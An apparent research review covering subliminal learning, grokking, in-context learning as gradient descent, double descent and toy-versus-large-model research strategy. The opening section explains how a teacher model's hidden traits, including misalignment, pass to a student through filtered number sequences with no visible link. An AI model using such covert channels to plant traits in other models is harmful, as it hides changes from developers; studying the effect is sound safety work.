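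## Subliminal learning: from a language model to a digit classifier and a theorem

The fine-tuning examples that cause emergent misalignment are visibly bad, but in *subliminal learning* a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's outputs that do not mention it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in language models in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. They also recreated it in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and proved a theorem about why it can happen.

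### A preference passed on through numbers

Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, which they call distillation. In Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, the teacher was a language model with an instruction to love owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, followed the same design with cats, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters:

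1. They gave the teacher the instruction "You love cats" and asked it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discarded any answer with a visible connection to cats. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, kept an answer only if it consisted entirely of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction.
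4. They asked this student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was.

The student chose cats in an average of 67.7% of its answers over six runs (95% confidence interval 49% to 86%), compared with 2.0% for the original model. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) obtained 91.1% with the same model in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Their control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, chose cats only 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers does not create the preference by itself. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted traits, including misalignment, through computer code and written reasoning.

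The signal seemed to depend on something that the teacher and student shared, and the obvious candidate was their starting weights. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the same numbers, the preference for cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. They also exchanged numbers between Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3 for three animals, and no preference rose by more than 1.3 points. If the numbers had contained hints, such as more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, these other models should have been able to pick them up too.

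### A digit classifier trained on noise

The digit experiment keeps the shared starting weights but removes language, pretraining and meaning. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a network of about 270,000 parameters with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits, and the other three, called auxiliary outputs, have no assigned meaning.

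The teacher and student start with the same random weights. The teacher learns to classify 50,000 images of digits, using a loss that excludes its three auxiliary outputs. The student then learns to match those three outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. It never trains on digits, labels or the teacher's digit outputs. Even so, it classified 55% of new digits correctly on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

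Li and colleagues ran several controls on a network with one hidden layer:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training on the teacher's outputs | 8.37% |
| Same starting weights, hidden layer frozen | 8.37% |
| Same starting weights, output weights frozen | 73.11% |

The last two rows show that the ability passes through the hidden layer. Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layer, which changes its auxiliary outputs. When the student learns to match those outputs, its own hidden layer moves in a similar direction, which can make its digit outputs more accurate even though they were not trained.

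### The theorem to first order

Let *θ*<sub>0</sub> be the shared starting weights and *f*(*x*; *θ*) the outputs that the student will match on an input *x*. Training moves the teacher's weights by a small step *δ<sub>T</sub>*. To first order, its outputs become:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\delta_T)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+J\,\delta_T$$

The matrix *J* gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The student starts at *θ*<sub>0</sub> and takes one gradient step, with learning rate *η*, to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

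$$\delta_S=\eta\,J^{T}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\delta_T)-f(x;\theta_0)\big)\approx\eta\,J^{T}J\,\delta_T$$

The dot product of the two steps is therefore:

$$\delta_T\cdot\delta_S\approx\eta\,\|J\,\delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student cannot move against the teacher's step, whatever the input. If the teacher took a gradient step on some loss, such as its error on digits, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

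For example, suppose a network has two weights and one auxiliary output. The teacher's step is (0.3, −0.1), and for a certain noise image *J* is (2, 1). The teacher's output rises by 2 × 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 1), or (0.1, 0.05). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two steps is still positive, at 0.025. If *J* were (1, 3), the teacher's output would not change, so the student's weights would not change either.

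A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so it can move away from the teacher. For example, if *J* were (−2, 1) and the student had to raise its output by the same 0.5, its step would be (−0.1, 0.05) and the dot product would be −0.035.

Real training satisfies few of the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | Digit classifier | Language model trained on numbers |
|---|---|---|
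| Both start from the same weights | yes | yes, if they come from the same model |
| The teacher's weights move by one small step | no, it trains on all the images five times | no, a fine-tuned teacher takes many steps and an instructed one takes none |
| The student takes one small step of plain gradient descent | no, it takes many steps with Adam | no, it takes many steps, usually with Adam |
| The student matches the teacher's outputs directly | yes | no, it learns from sampled tokens that have passed a filter |

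The second row shows a serious gap. In the main language-model experiments, the teacher's preference comes from an instruction and the teacher's weights never change, so the theorem does not apply directly. Cloud and colleagues also used fine-tuned teachers, which are closer to the theorem's setting. But in Blank and colleagues' version, students of a fine-tuned teacher reached a cat preference of only 19.2%, even after nine passes through the data.

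### Beyond a single step

The digit classifier still follows the first-order account well. Kitkana and Arora compared each student update with the direction that would most reduce the error on digits. The two agreed in 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed the helpful part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. The student therefore learns to classify digits through many barely aligned steps. But this intervention would block almost any gradual learning of digits, so it does not explain why the steps stay aligned after the first.

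A prediction made in advance is better evidence. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) measured the angle between the student's first update and the teacher's total movement, before training the student. Across 54 kinds of noise, the cosine of this angle had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's final accuracy. For noise with only fine detail, the angle predicted an accuracy of 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected little transfer.

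The approximation becomes less accurate as the teacher moves further from its initial weights. When Zhang and Chen (2026) increased the teacher's learning rate in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, student accuracy first rose, because the teacher had learned more, and then fell.

Subliminal learning may not require shared starting weights, even in the digit classifier. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) conclude that the teacher and student need compatible output weights rather than closely matched networks. Li and colleagues' control changed the hidden and output weights together, so it could not distinguish between the two explanations.

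### Which traits transfer in language models

The theorem does not predict which traits a language model will pass on. Blank and colleagues found that instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its hidden state in a fairly constant direction, and that fine-tuning a student on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. The preference no longer transferred when they removed this direction from the teacher as it generated numbers. They could also transmit the preference through numbers from a model they had steered along the direction instead of giving it the instruction.

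This helps close the gap in the theorem, because adding a constant vector to the hidden state has the same effect as changing constants in the model's weights. It also helps explain the differences between traits. For four of 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the direction could not steer the model towards naming the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred.

Hadley and Gultepe found a conflicting result with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They froze the student and trained only one vector, which was added to its hidden state. This worked on numbers from a steered teacher but not on numbers from an instructed one, although ordinary LoRA fine-tuning worked on both. In some models, therefore, a single direction may not fully describe what an instruction does.

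Other researchers have looked for the signal in particular tokens. Zur and colleagues proposed that some number tokens are linked to animal tokens, such as "087" to "owl", so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues later showed that preferences transfer even without such linked tokens in the training data. Schrodi's group traced most of the signal to a small number of *divergence tokens*, which occur where teachers with different preferences would predict different next numbers.

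### Brittle signals and arbitrary connections

Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that small changes to the data, such as shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's answers, can destroy the signal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that subliminal learning also disappeared when fine-tuning left out the chat template, the standard markers around each message.

That paper's title overstates the role of LoRA. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) reports the effect with every size of LoRA addition tested and with full fine-tuning. Some of the reported failures probably came from poor tuning, as can happen when a small model seems to lack an effect.

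Hadley and Gultepe suggest that a teacher behaves almost like a random network when it turns a preference into numbers. The connections between cats and particular numbers would then be arbitrary results of the teacher's weights, and only a student with the same arbitrary connections could learn the preference from the numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the altered model as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the preference, noise should weaken the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They tried only one way of adding noise, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive.

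The connections cannot be completely random, because related traits affect one another. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much more likely each student was than the original model to give each of 30 answers. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait, and in 56.4%, an answer from the same group, such as a colour of similar hue, did.

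Traits that shifted the teacher's number probabilities in similar ways also tended to transfer to each other, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. Both findings make sense if the link between a direction in the hidden state and the numbers is arbitrary but smooth. Emerald and green have similar directions, so they would affect the numbers in similar ways, even though the numbers have nothing to do with colour.

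### A shared condition rather than a shared mechanism

In both the digit classifier and the language models, transfer is usually much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same weights. The theorem plausibly explains this, but starting from the same weights is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for strong transfer.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested thousands of students, mostly based on Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student:

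| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Students above every control | Median gain among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. These effects are so small that a few runs could easily miss them. In Pythia, the frequencies of the numbers carried much of the signal. When Tang and colleagues drew every number independently, using only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers, 40 to 92% of the same-model transfer remained. In OLMo models with 1 billion parameters, only 5 to 36% remained, which is closer to the earlier results from shuffling.

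Shared starting weights are not enough for strong transfer. When the teacher and student started from the same Pythia checkpoint, transfer was weak at early checkpoints and rose sharply later in pretraining. The early teachers had already acquired a nearly perfect preference, so the weak transfer was not due to a weak preference in the teacher. Some checkpoints also made better teachers than students.

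The mechanisms seem to differ as well, although one apparent difference may come from tuning. Blank and colleagues could produce the effect in language models only with Adam or a similar learning rule, whereas Cloud and colleagues reported that a single step of plain gradient descent was enough in small networks. But Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia with plain gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate. A clearer difference appeared when Madl trained language models to match a teacher that favoured the word "seven", but left "seven" out of the loss. In Pythia-410M, the probability of "seven" still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%, because the student learned to favour similar tokens such as "eight" and "nine". When Madl removed the overlap between the output vector for "seven" and those of its neighbours, the probability fell below 0.1%. In the usual experiments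 with number sequences, this route accounted for only a small effect, so it is probably not the main one there.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that language models can also pass on abilities, such as counting letters or predicting the outputs of a randomly initialized network, although this depends heavily on the exact setup. So the difference between the two cases is not simply that one involves an ability and the other a preference. But the angle that predicted the digit classifier's accuracy so well predicted the favoured words in Madl's 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model no better than chance.

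## Effects first found in toy models and the search for them in large ones

When researchers first find an effect in a toy model, they don't yet know whether large models show anything like it. By contrast, researchers already knew that subliminal learning occurs in language models when they recreated it in a digit classifier.

### Grokking and the role of weight decay

Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported grokking in January 2022. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the team discovered it after accidentally training a small network for much longer than usual. The network soon memorized a small set of arithmetic-like examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%.

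Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe a competition between two circuits, one that memorizes the training examples and one that applies a general rule. Weight decay decides between them. It acts like a penalty added to the prediction loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Here *θ* is the list of all the weights and *α* is the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is correct, the network can still reduce its prediction loss by making its logits larger, which makes its predictions more confident. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which increase the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn. The network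 memorizes first, and training then gradually replaces the memorizing circuit with the general one because this lowers the total loss.

The team tested this account in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers whose strengths could grow during training. Performance on new examples never improved when the general table was less efficient than the memorizing one, and it improved without a delay when the strengths of both tables grew equally fast.

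Dataset size matters because memorizing each new example requires larger weights, while a general rule already covers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs a squared weight length of 100 to give confident answers, and that memorizing needs 0.1 per example. Memorizing 500 examples then needs only 50, so the network keeps memorizing. Memorizing 2,000 needs 200, so the network switches to the general circuit. The two needs are equal at 1,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Changing *α* multiplies the penalty on both sets of weights by the same factor, so it can affect how long grokking takes but not the critical size.

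Varma and colleagues used this theory to predict two effects that they believed nobody had reported, and found both. A network that had already generalized went back to memorizing when they continued training it on a dataset smaller than the critical size. A network trained on a dataset near the critical size improved late and only partially, to 83% accuracy on new examples.

The delay may have causes other than weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can grok without weight decay. In that model, the delay also depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal and the ratio of examples to dimensions.

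### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Large language models train on most of their text about once, so they have no small, fixed set of examples to memorize before they generalize. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that grokking also tends to weaken in small networks as the dataset grows. *Omnigrok* reports grokking on images, language and molecules, sometimes in a less dramatic form, but Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that researchers produced it on such data by greatly enlarging the starting weights.

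*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

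The model memorized different passages, and improved on different questions, at different points in training. Li and colleagues therefore grouped passages by when the model memorized them, and questions by when it began to answer them consistently. They then paired passage groups with question groups of similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they present, accuracy on the questions jumped some time after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages that the model memorized later.

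The grouping creates part of this pattern. If researchers group questions by the checkpoint at which a model starts to get them right, accuracy on each group has to jump at that checkpoint. "Memorized" also has an unusual meaning here because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the loss on a passage can become low before the model has seen it.

They also found a possible way to monitor generalization without a test. In each layer, the model selects experts to process a passage, and these selections form the passage's path through the model. After the loss levelled off, the paths of different passages became more alike, and their similarity correlated with test accuracy at 0.93 to 0.98. However, these figures come from at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

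Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the delays come from pretraining. They separate examples a model has seen from ones it has not. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of C4, then tested them on pairs of sentences. One test was whether the models gave a higher probability to "Raymond is selling this sketch" than to "Raymond is selling this sketches". They counted a pair as seen if either version of its key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text.

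In runs of 2,000 steps, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on unseen pairs 100 to 900 steps after reaching it on seen pairs. When the team split the same pairs at random, lags this long were usually rare.

These results give little idea of how common such delays are. Only six of 67 grammatical tests met the team's conditions for measuring a lag, and the team dropped one of those because it showed no lag. The random groups also don't rule out word frequency as a simpler explanation. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and a model would learn such phrases sooner even if it hadn't seen them.

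The studies use "grokking" for different things:

| | Power and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Muckatira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | small set, repeated many times | text seen about once | text seen about once |
| Sign of learning | near-perfect training accuracy | low, stable loss on a passage | 80% accuracy on pairs with a seen phrase |
| Sign of generalization | high accuracy on new examples of the same task | correct answers on related test questions | 80% accuracy on pairs without a seen phrase |

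None of this work has found grokking in its original sense in the pretraining of a large language model. The delays may be real, but the models don't spend a long period with near-perfect accuracy on training examples while performing at chance on new ones. A closer test would add an artificial task to the pretraining text, repeat some of its examples many times, hold back the rest, and measure accuracy on the repeated and held-back examples.

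### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Unlike grokking, in-context learning happens without changes to the weights. In 2022, two teams showed that a transformer can nevertheless reproduce the result of a training step while reading a prompt.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, used linear regression as a toy task. The prompt contains *N* examples, each with an input *x<sub>i</sub>* and an answer *y<sub>i</sub>* = *w*·*x<sub>i</sub>*, followed by a new input *x*. The hidden weights *w* are different in every prompt. If a learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on the squared error, with learning rate *η*, its weights and its answer to the new input are:

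$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i,\qquad \Delta w\cdot x=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

The formula for the answer is also the formula for an attention head without softmax. The new input is the query, each example's input is a key, and each example's answer is a value. Suppose the hidden weights are (2, 3), the new input is (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.8:

| Example | Key | Value | Key · query | Value × (key · query) |
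|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | 15 |

The products add up to 19. Multiplying by *η*/*N*, which is 0.4, gives 7.6, close to the correct answer of 7. Taking the gradient step explicitly gives weights of 0.4 × (7, 5) = (2.8, 2) and the same answer, since 2.8 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 7.6. If the learner starts from weights other than zero, the values are its errors on the examples instead of the answers.

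The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues checked whether training produces them. They trained a single attention layer without softmax on a stream of new regression problems, mostly with ten examples of ten numbers each. Its weights matched the constructed ones, apart from rescaling that does not affect the output, and it performed as well as one gradient step. Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also transformed the inputs in a way that sped up learning.

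Akyürek and colleagues independently found a more complicated construction that also uses feed-forward layers. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) reports that they saw gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved more like the exact least-squares solution. So the mechanism may change with model size even on the toy task.

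Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### Tests on pretrained language models

In 2023, Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that examples in a prompt affect a pretrained language model much as fine-tuning on those examples would. In the regression task, by contrast, the gradient step updates a small linear model that the transformer represents internally, not the transformer's own weights.

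Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated Dai's comparison with the same kind of 1.3-billion-parameter model. They measured how each attention layer's output changed when they put examples in the prompt, and how it changed when they fine-tuned the model on those examples. The cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.04 to 0.17 on five datasets, about the same as in untrained models (0.04 to 0.18), which cannot learn in context. Dai's version of the measure normalized the outputs before subtracting them, which could give even two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

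The results were less one-sided for attention scores, where the trained model had clearly higher similarity than the untrained one on three of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues also noticed that fine-tuning uses information unavailable in a forward pass. The gradient for an early layer depends on all later layers, but in a forward pass each layer receives only the output of earlier ones. A version of gradient descent that updates each layer separately raised the average similarity of attention outputs over six datasets from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

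Shen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. Changing the order of the examples in the prompt changed the model's predictions, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch ignores order. The predictions were also more sensitive to order than those of models fine-tuned with learning rules that can depend on it. These results rule out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent, but not an approximate resemblance.

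Fine-tuning was also much less accurate than in-context learning with few examples. On four language tasks, its accuracy was 36% to 49% with eight examples. It needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, similar to in-context learning with far fewer.

Their argument based on the number of zeros in LLaMA's query and key matrices is weaker. The regression construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries to be zero, and far fewer were close to zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, so matrices with few zeros could do the same calculation.

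Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, as a stand-in for updating a small internal model, but this did not reproduce in-context learning either. They could not test every possible set of weights, so the original idea remains open for language models. The claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model has little support.

### Context as a change to the weights

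A later defence avoids the unrealistic assumptions about attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the weights of its feed-forward layer. Let *a* be the attention layer's output without the context and *a* + *δ* its output with the context. If *W* is the feed-forward layer's first matrix, the smallest equivalent change is:

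$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\|a\|^2}$$

For example, let *W* be (1, 3), *a* be (1, 2) and *δ* be (1, 0). With the context, the result is (1, 3)·(2, 2), or 8. The formula changes *W* by (0.2, 0.4), and applying the new weights to the old input gives (1.2, 3.4)·(1, 2), which is also 8. The change has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA additions.

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues can also write the changes from successive tokens as gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written that way. Their stronger evidence comes from a transformer trained on linear regression, where the changes pointed in much the same direction as real fine-tuning updates. They did not test this on a language model. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025)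 extends the mathematics and also leaves models trained on language to future work.

In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) apply a similar idea to prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They show that attention can imitate a form of reinforcement learning, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

According to *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new example according to the most similar known ones. The regression formula helps explain why it resembles both, since the formula also weights each known answer by how well its input matches the new one. The paper also cites a 2025 test in which rare examples influenced language models more than common ones, as they would in a learner that corrects its errors. This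 is consistent with gradient descent, but other error-correcting methods could have the same effect.

### Double descent and lottery tickets

Traditional statistics predicts that adding parameters to a model first lowers its error on new data and then raises it, as the model starts to fit noise. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues showed that the error can fall a second time if the number of parameters keeps growing, a pattern called double descent. The peak between the two descents usually occurs where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. At that point there may be only one way to fit them all, even if it is erratic, while a larger model can fit them in many ways, including smoother ones.

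Jeffares and van der Schaar give two reasons why developers seldom encounter double descent. Appropriate regularization, such as stopping training early, removes the peak in test error, and most developers already use some. The number of parameters can also be a poor measure of how complex a network's behaviour is. Accordingly, double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. It still led researchers to reconsider the traditional view of overfitting and the role of memorization in learning.

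In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which states that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well on its own. To find such a "ticket", researchers train the full network, remove the least useful weights, return the remaining ones to their starting values and train again. Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the evidence for tickets strong. However, this method saves no training, because researchers must train the full network first. Attempts to find tickets in advance have made little progress, and current hardware may not run networks with scattered missing weights much faster. By 2023, Frankle no longer thought people should work on lottery tickets.

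The idea that a small share of the weights accounts for most of a model's performance has influenced methods for compressing models and for fine-tuning only some of their parameters. Grokking also prompted research that found numerical problems in softmax and a more stable alternative.

### Numbers as angles in language models

The trigonometric representation of numbers is a clearer success. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) notes that researchers had found it by analysing small networks after they grokked. In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, its author wrote that the small model and clean task had made the problem unusually easy, and that people often overrate the work. Language models would not necessarily represent numbers in the same way.

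Circles can also help language models add ordinary numbers, the kind they usually add, even though these do not wrap around like hours on a clock. To add 27 and 38, a model could place each number on a circle that repeats every ten. They would be at 252° and 288°, which add up to a full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. If the model also has a rough estimate that the answer is between 61 and 69, only 65 fits.

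*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) studies GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that the researchers fine-tuned on addition. The feed-forward layers mainly estimated the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly computed remainders, such as whether the answer was odd or even. Interventions confirmed that the model's answers depended on both the size estimates and the remainders.

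*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found related representations in three pretrained models with about 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models represented each number as a point on a helix, which combines circles with a line that represents the number's size. The circles had periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. Replacing parts of the hidden state with values calculated from the helix largely preserved the models' ability to add, which is evidence that the models use the helix for addition.

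The evidence for a shared algorithm is weaker than the evidence for a shared representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use the clock method, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. As described earlier, researchers now dispute whether even the small networks use that method.

The circles also seem to arise differently in the two kinds of model. In the small networks, training on modular addition was enough to produce them. GPT-2 XL trained on addition from scratch learned to estimate size but did not use the circles needed for exact remainders, and it was less accurate. Giving an untrained model the pretrained embeddings fixed this, so the circles probably came from how numbers appear in ordinary text. The toy model helped researchers recognize the representation, but its explanation of why the circles form does not apply to the language model.

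### Why some effects do not turn up

When a search fails, the cause determines which experiment is worth doing next:

| Cause | Example | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The necessary condition is absent at scale | Double descent, which regularization removes | Restore the condition in a large model and see whether the effect returns |
| Averaging hides the effect | Possible delays in learning individual skills | Track each skill separately, using groups chosen in advance |
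| A different mechanism does the job | Few-shot learning through function-vector heads | Suppress that mechanism during training and see whether the toy model's mechanism develops |
| Nobody has run the right test | Gradient steps on a small model inside a language model | Test a prediction that rival mechanisms do not share |

Averaging can hide abrupt changes. If ten skills each jump from 50% to 100% accuracy at different times, the average rises by only 5 points at each jump and looks gradual. Muckatira and colleagues saw something like this when different grammatical skills improved at different checkpoints while the overall training loss fell smoothly. Standard grokking is more likely to be absent than hidden, because pretraining lacks a small dataset that the model sees many times.

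It is harder to say why researchers have not found gradient descent inside language models. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites the finding that few-shot learning in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads, which suggests that these models learn from examples by a different mechanism. But they might still use something like gradient descent to compute the function vector from the examples.

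Regression prompts could help distinguish the possibilities, because different methods produce different intermediate answers. In the example with hidden weights (2, 3), one gradient step gives 7.6 and a second gives 7.2. Exact least squares gives 7 immediately, and copying the answer of the nearest example gives 5. Researchers could read out a language model's prediction after each layer on many such problems and check which method's answers the predictions match.

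## Why starting from large models often yields more, and when it does not

Researchers have looked for gradient descent inside language models since 2022 and still don't know whether it is there. Projects that start from large models avoid this kind of search because someone has already seen the effect in one. This is an advantage, but it doesn't show which direction is the better use of research effort.

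### Advantages of starting from a large model

An effect noticed in a large model exists in at least one realistic system, so explaining it is useful even if the explanation applies to nothing else. The effect may still depend on how it was measured or which model was tested. The jump in outlier features at 6.7 billion parameters depended partly on the researchers' cut-offs, and training on insecure code makes GPT-4o broadly misaligned but not most open models. Some effects also fade when architectures change, as the attention sink largely does in models with gated attention.

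Researchers can easily produce many effects in toy models. Ten design choices about the data, network and training, with three options for each, allow 59,049 toy models, and many of them will do something odd. Developers train large models in a much narrower range of ways, so most of these oddities probably don't occur in large models. Researchers who start from toy models are more likely to find effects that do occur there if they copy the conditions of real training, but they rarely know in advance which conditions matter.

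In *What's the difference* (2026), Liu replies that as models grow, an effect seen in small models can become stronger, fade, or turn into a different effect with the same cause. Liu thinks critics consider only fading, and is betting on the other two, but would lean towards the critics if every effect turned out to fade. The third possibility is hard to test, because a determined researcher could present almost any behaviour of a large model as a transformed version of an effect in a small one. To make the claim convincing, researchers would have to name the shared cause and intervene on it in both models.

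A large model also provides measurements that a small one has to match. Wortsman and colleagues knew what a failed training run looked like, so they could tell when they had reproduced one in a small model. But a measurement can mislead, as it did when researchers treated better prediction late in a passage as a sign of few-shot learning. Testing the small model's explanation in the large model also requires money and access to the large model's weights, which outsiders often lack. Liu accepts that universities cannot afford to train the largest models and wants companies to release them, or at least publish the effects they see. Academics would first have to use small models to work out what is worth observing.

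Finally, researchers who start from large models often have users waiting for a remedy. Developers soon adopted z-loss and QK-norm, for example. But developers need the remedy whether or not it comes with an explanation. Google's teams had working remedies for both training failures before Wortsman and colleagues reproduced them in small models.

### An expected-yield calculation with invented numbers

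Suppose that a project succeeds if it produces an explanation that holds in a large model. Its chance of success is then the product of four probabilities. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Large-first | Toy-first |
|---|---|---|
| The effect occurs in large models | 100% | 5% |
| It also occurs in a small model | 40% | 100% |
| Researchers explain the small version | 50% | 80% |
| The explanation holds in the large model | 50% | 50% |
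| **Chance of success** | **10%** | **2%** |
| Cost per project | 5 units | 2 units |
| **Successes per 100 units of cost** | **2** | **1** |

With these numbers, large-first research is twice as productive, even though each project takes more resources. Halving any of the probabilities would halve the yield, so the least certain one matters most. The chance of reproducing a large model's effect in a small one might be anywhere from 20% to 80%, which would give large-first research one to four successes. The share of toy effects with a counterpart in large models is much harder to guess. At 1%, toy-first research would have 0.2 successes, and at 50% it would have 10. The two directions are equally productive at 10%, so the argument for starting with large models depends mainly on the belief that counterparts are rare.

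The calculation also treats all successes as equally valuable. Suppose instead that one toy-first success in 20 leads to a general theory worth 100 ordinary successes. The average toy-first success is then worth 5.95 ordinary successes, and toy-first research becomes almost three times as productive as large-first research. Many arguments for starting small are about rare, very valuable successes like this.

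### Understanding a model completely

Defenders of toy models often cite Gregor Mendel, who worked out basic rules of heredity by breeding peas. Peas have a few distinct traits that are easy to follow from one generation to the next, though they are not typical of all living things. Similarly, researchers can hope to understand a very small network completely and so learn what a complete explanation looks like.

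ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of networks for this purpose, with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest of these handles two numbers, *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>, so it only has to find the smaller one. It reads them one at a time, using two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. After analysing the trained network, ARC wrote a perfect version by hand:

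$$h_1=\text{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}x_0\\-x_0\end{pmatrix},\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}\left(\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}h_1+\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\-x_1\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

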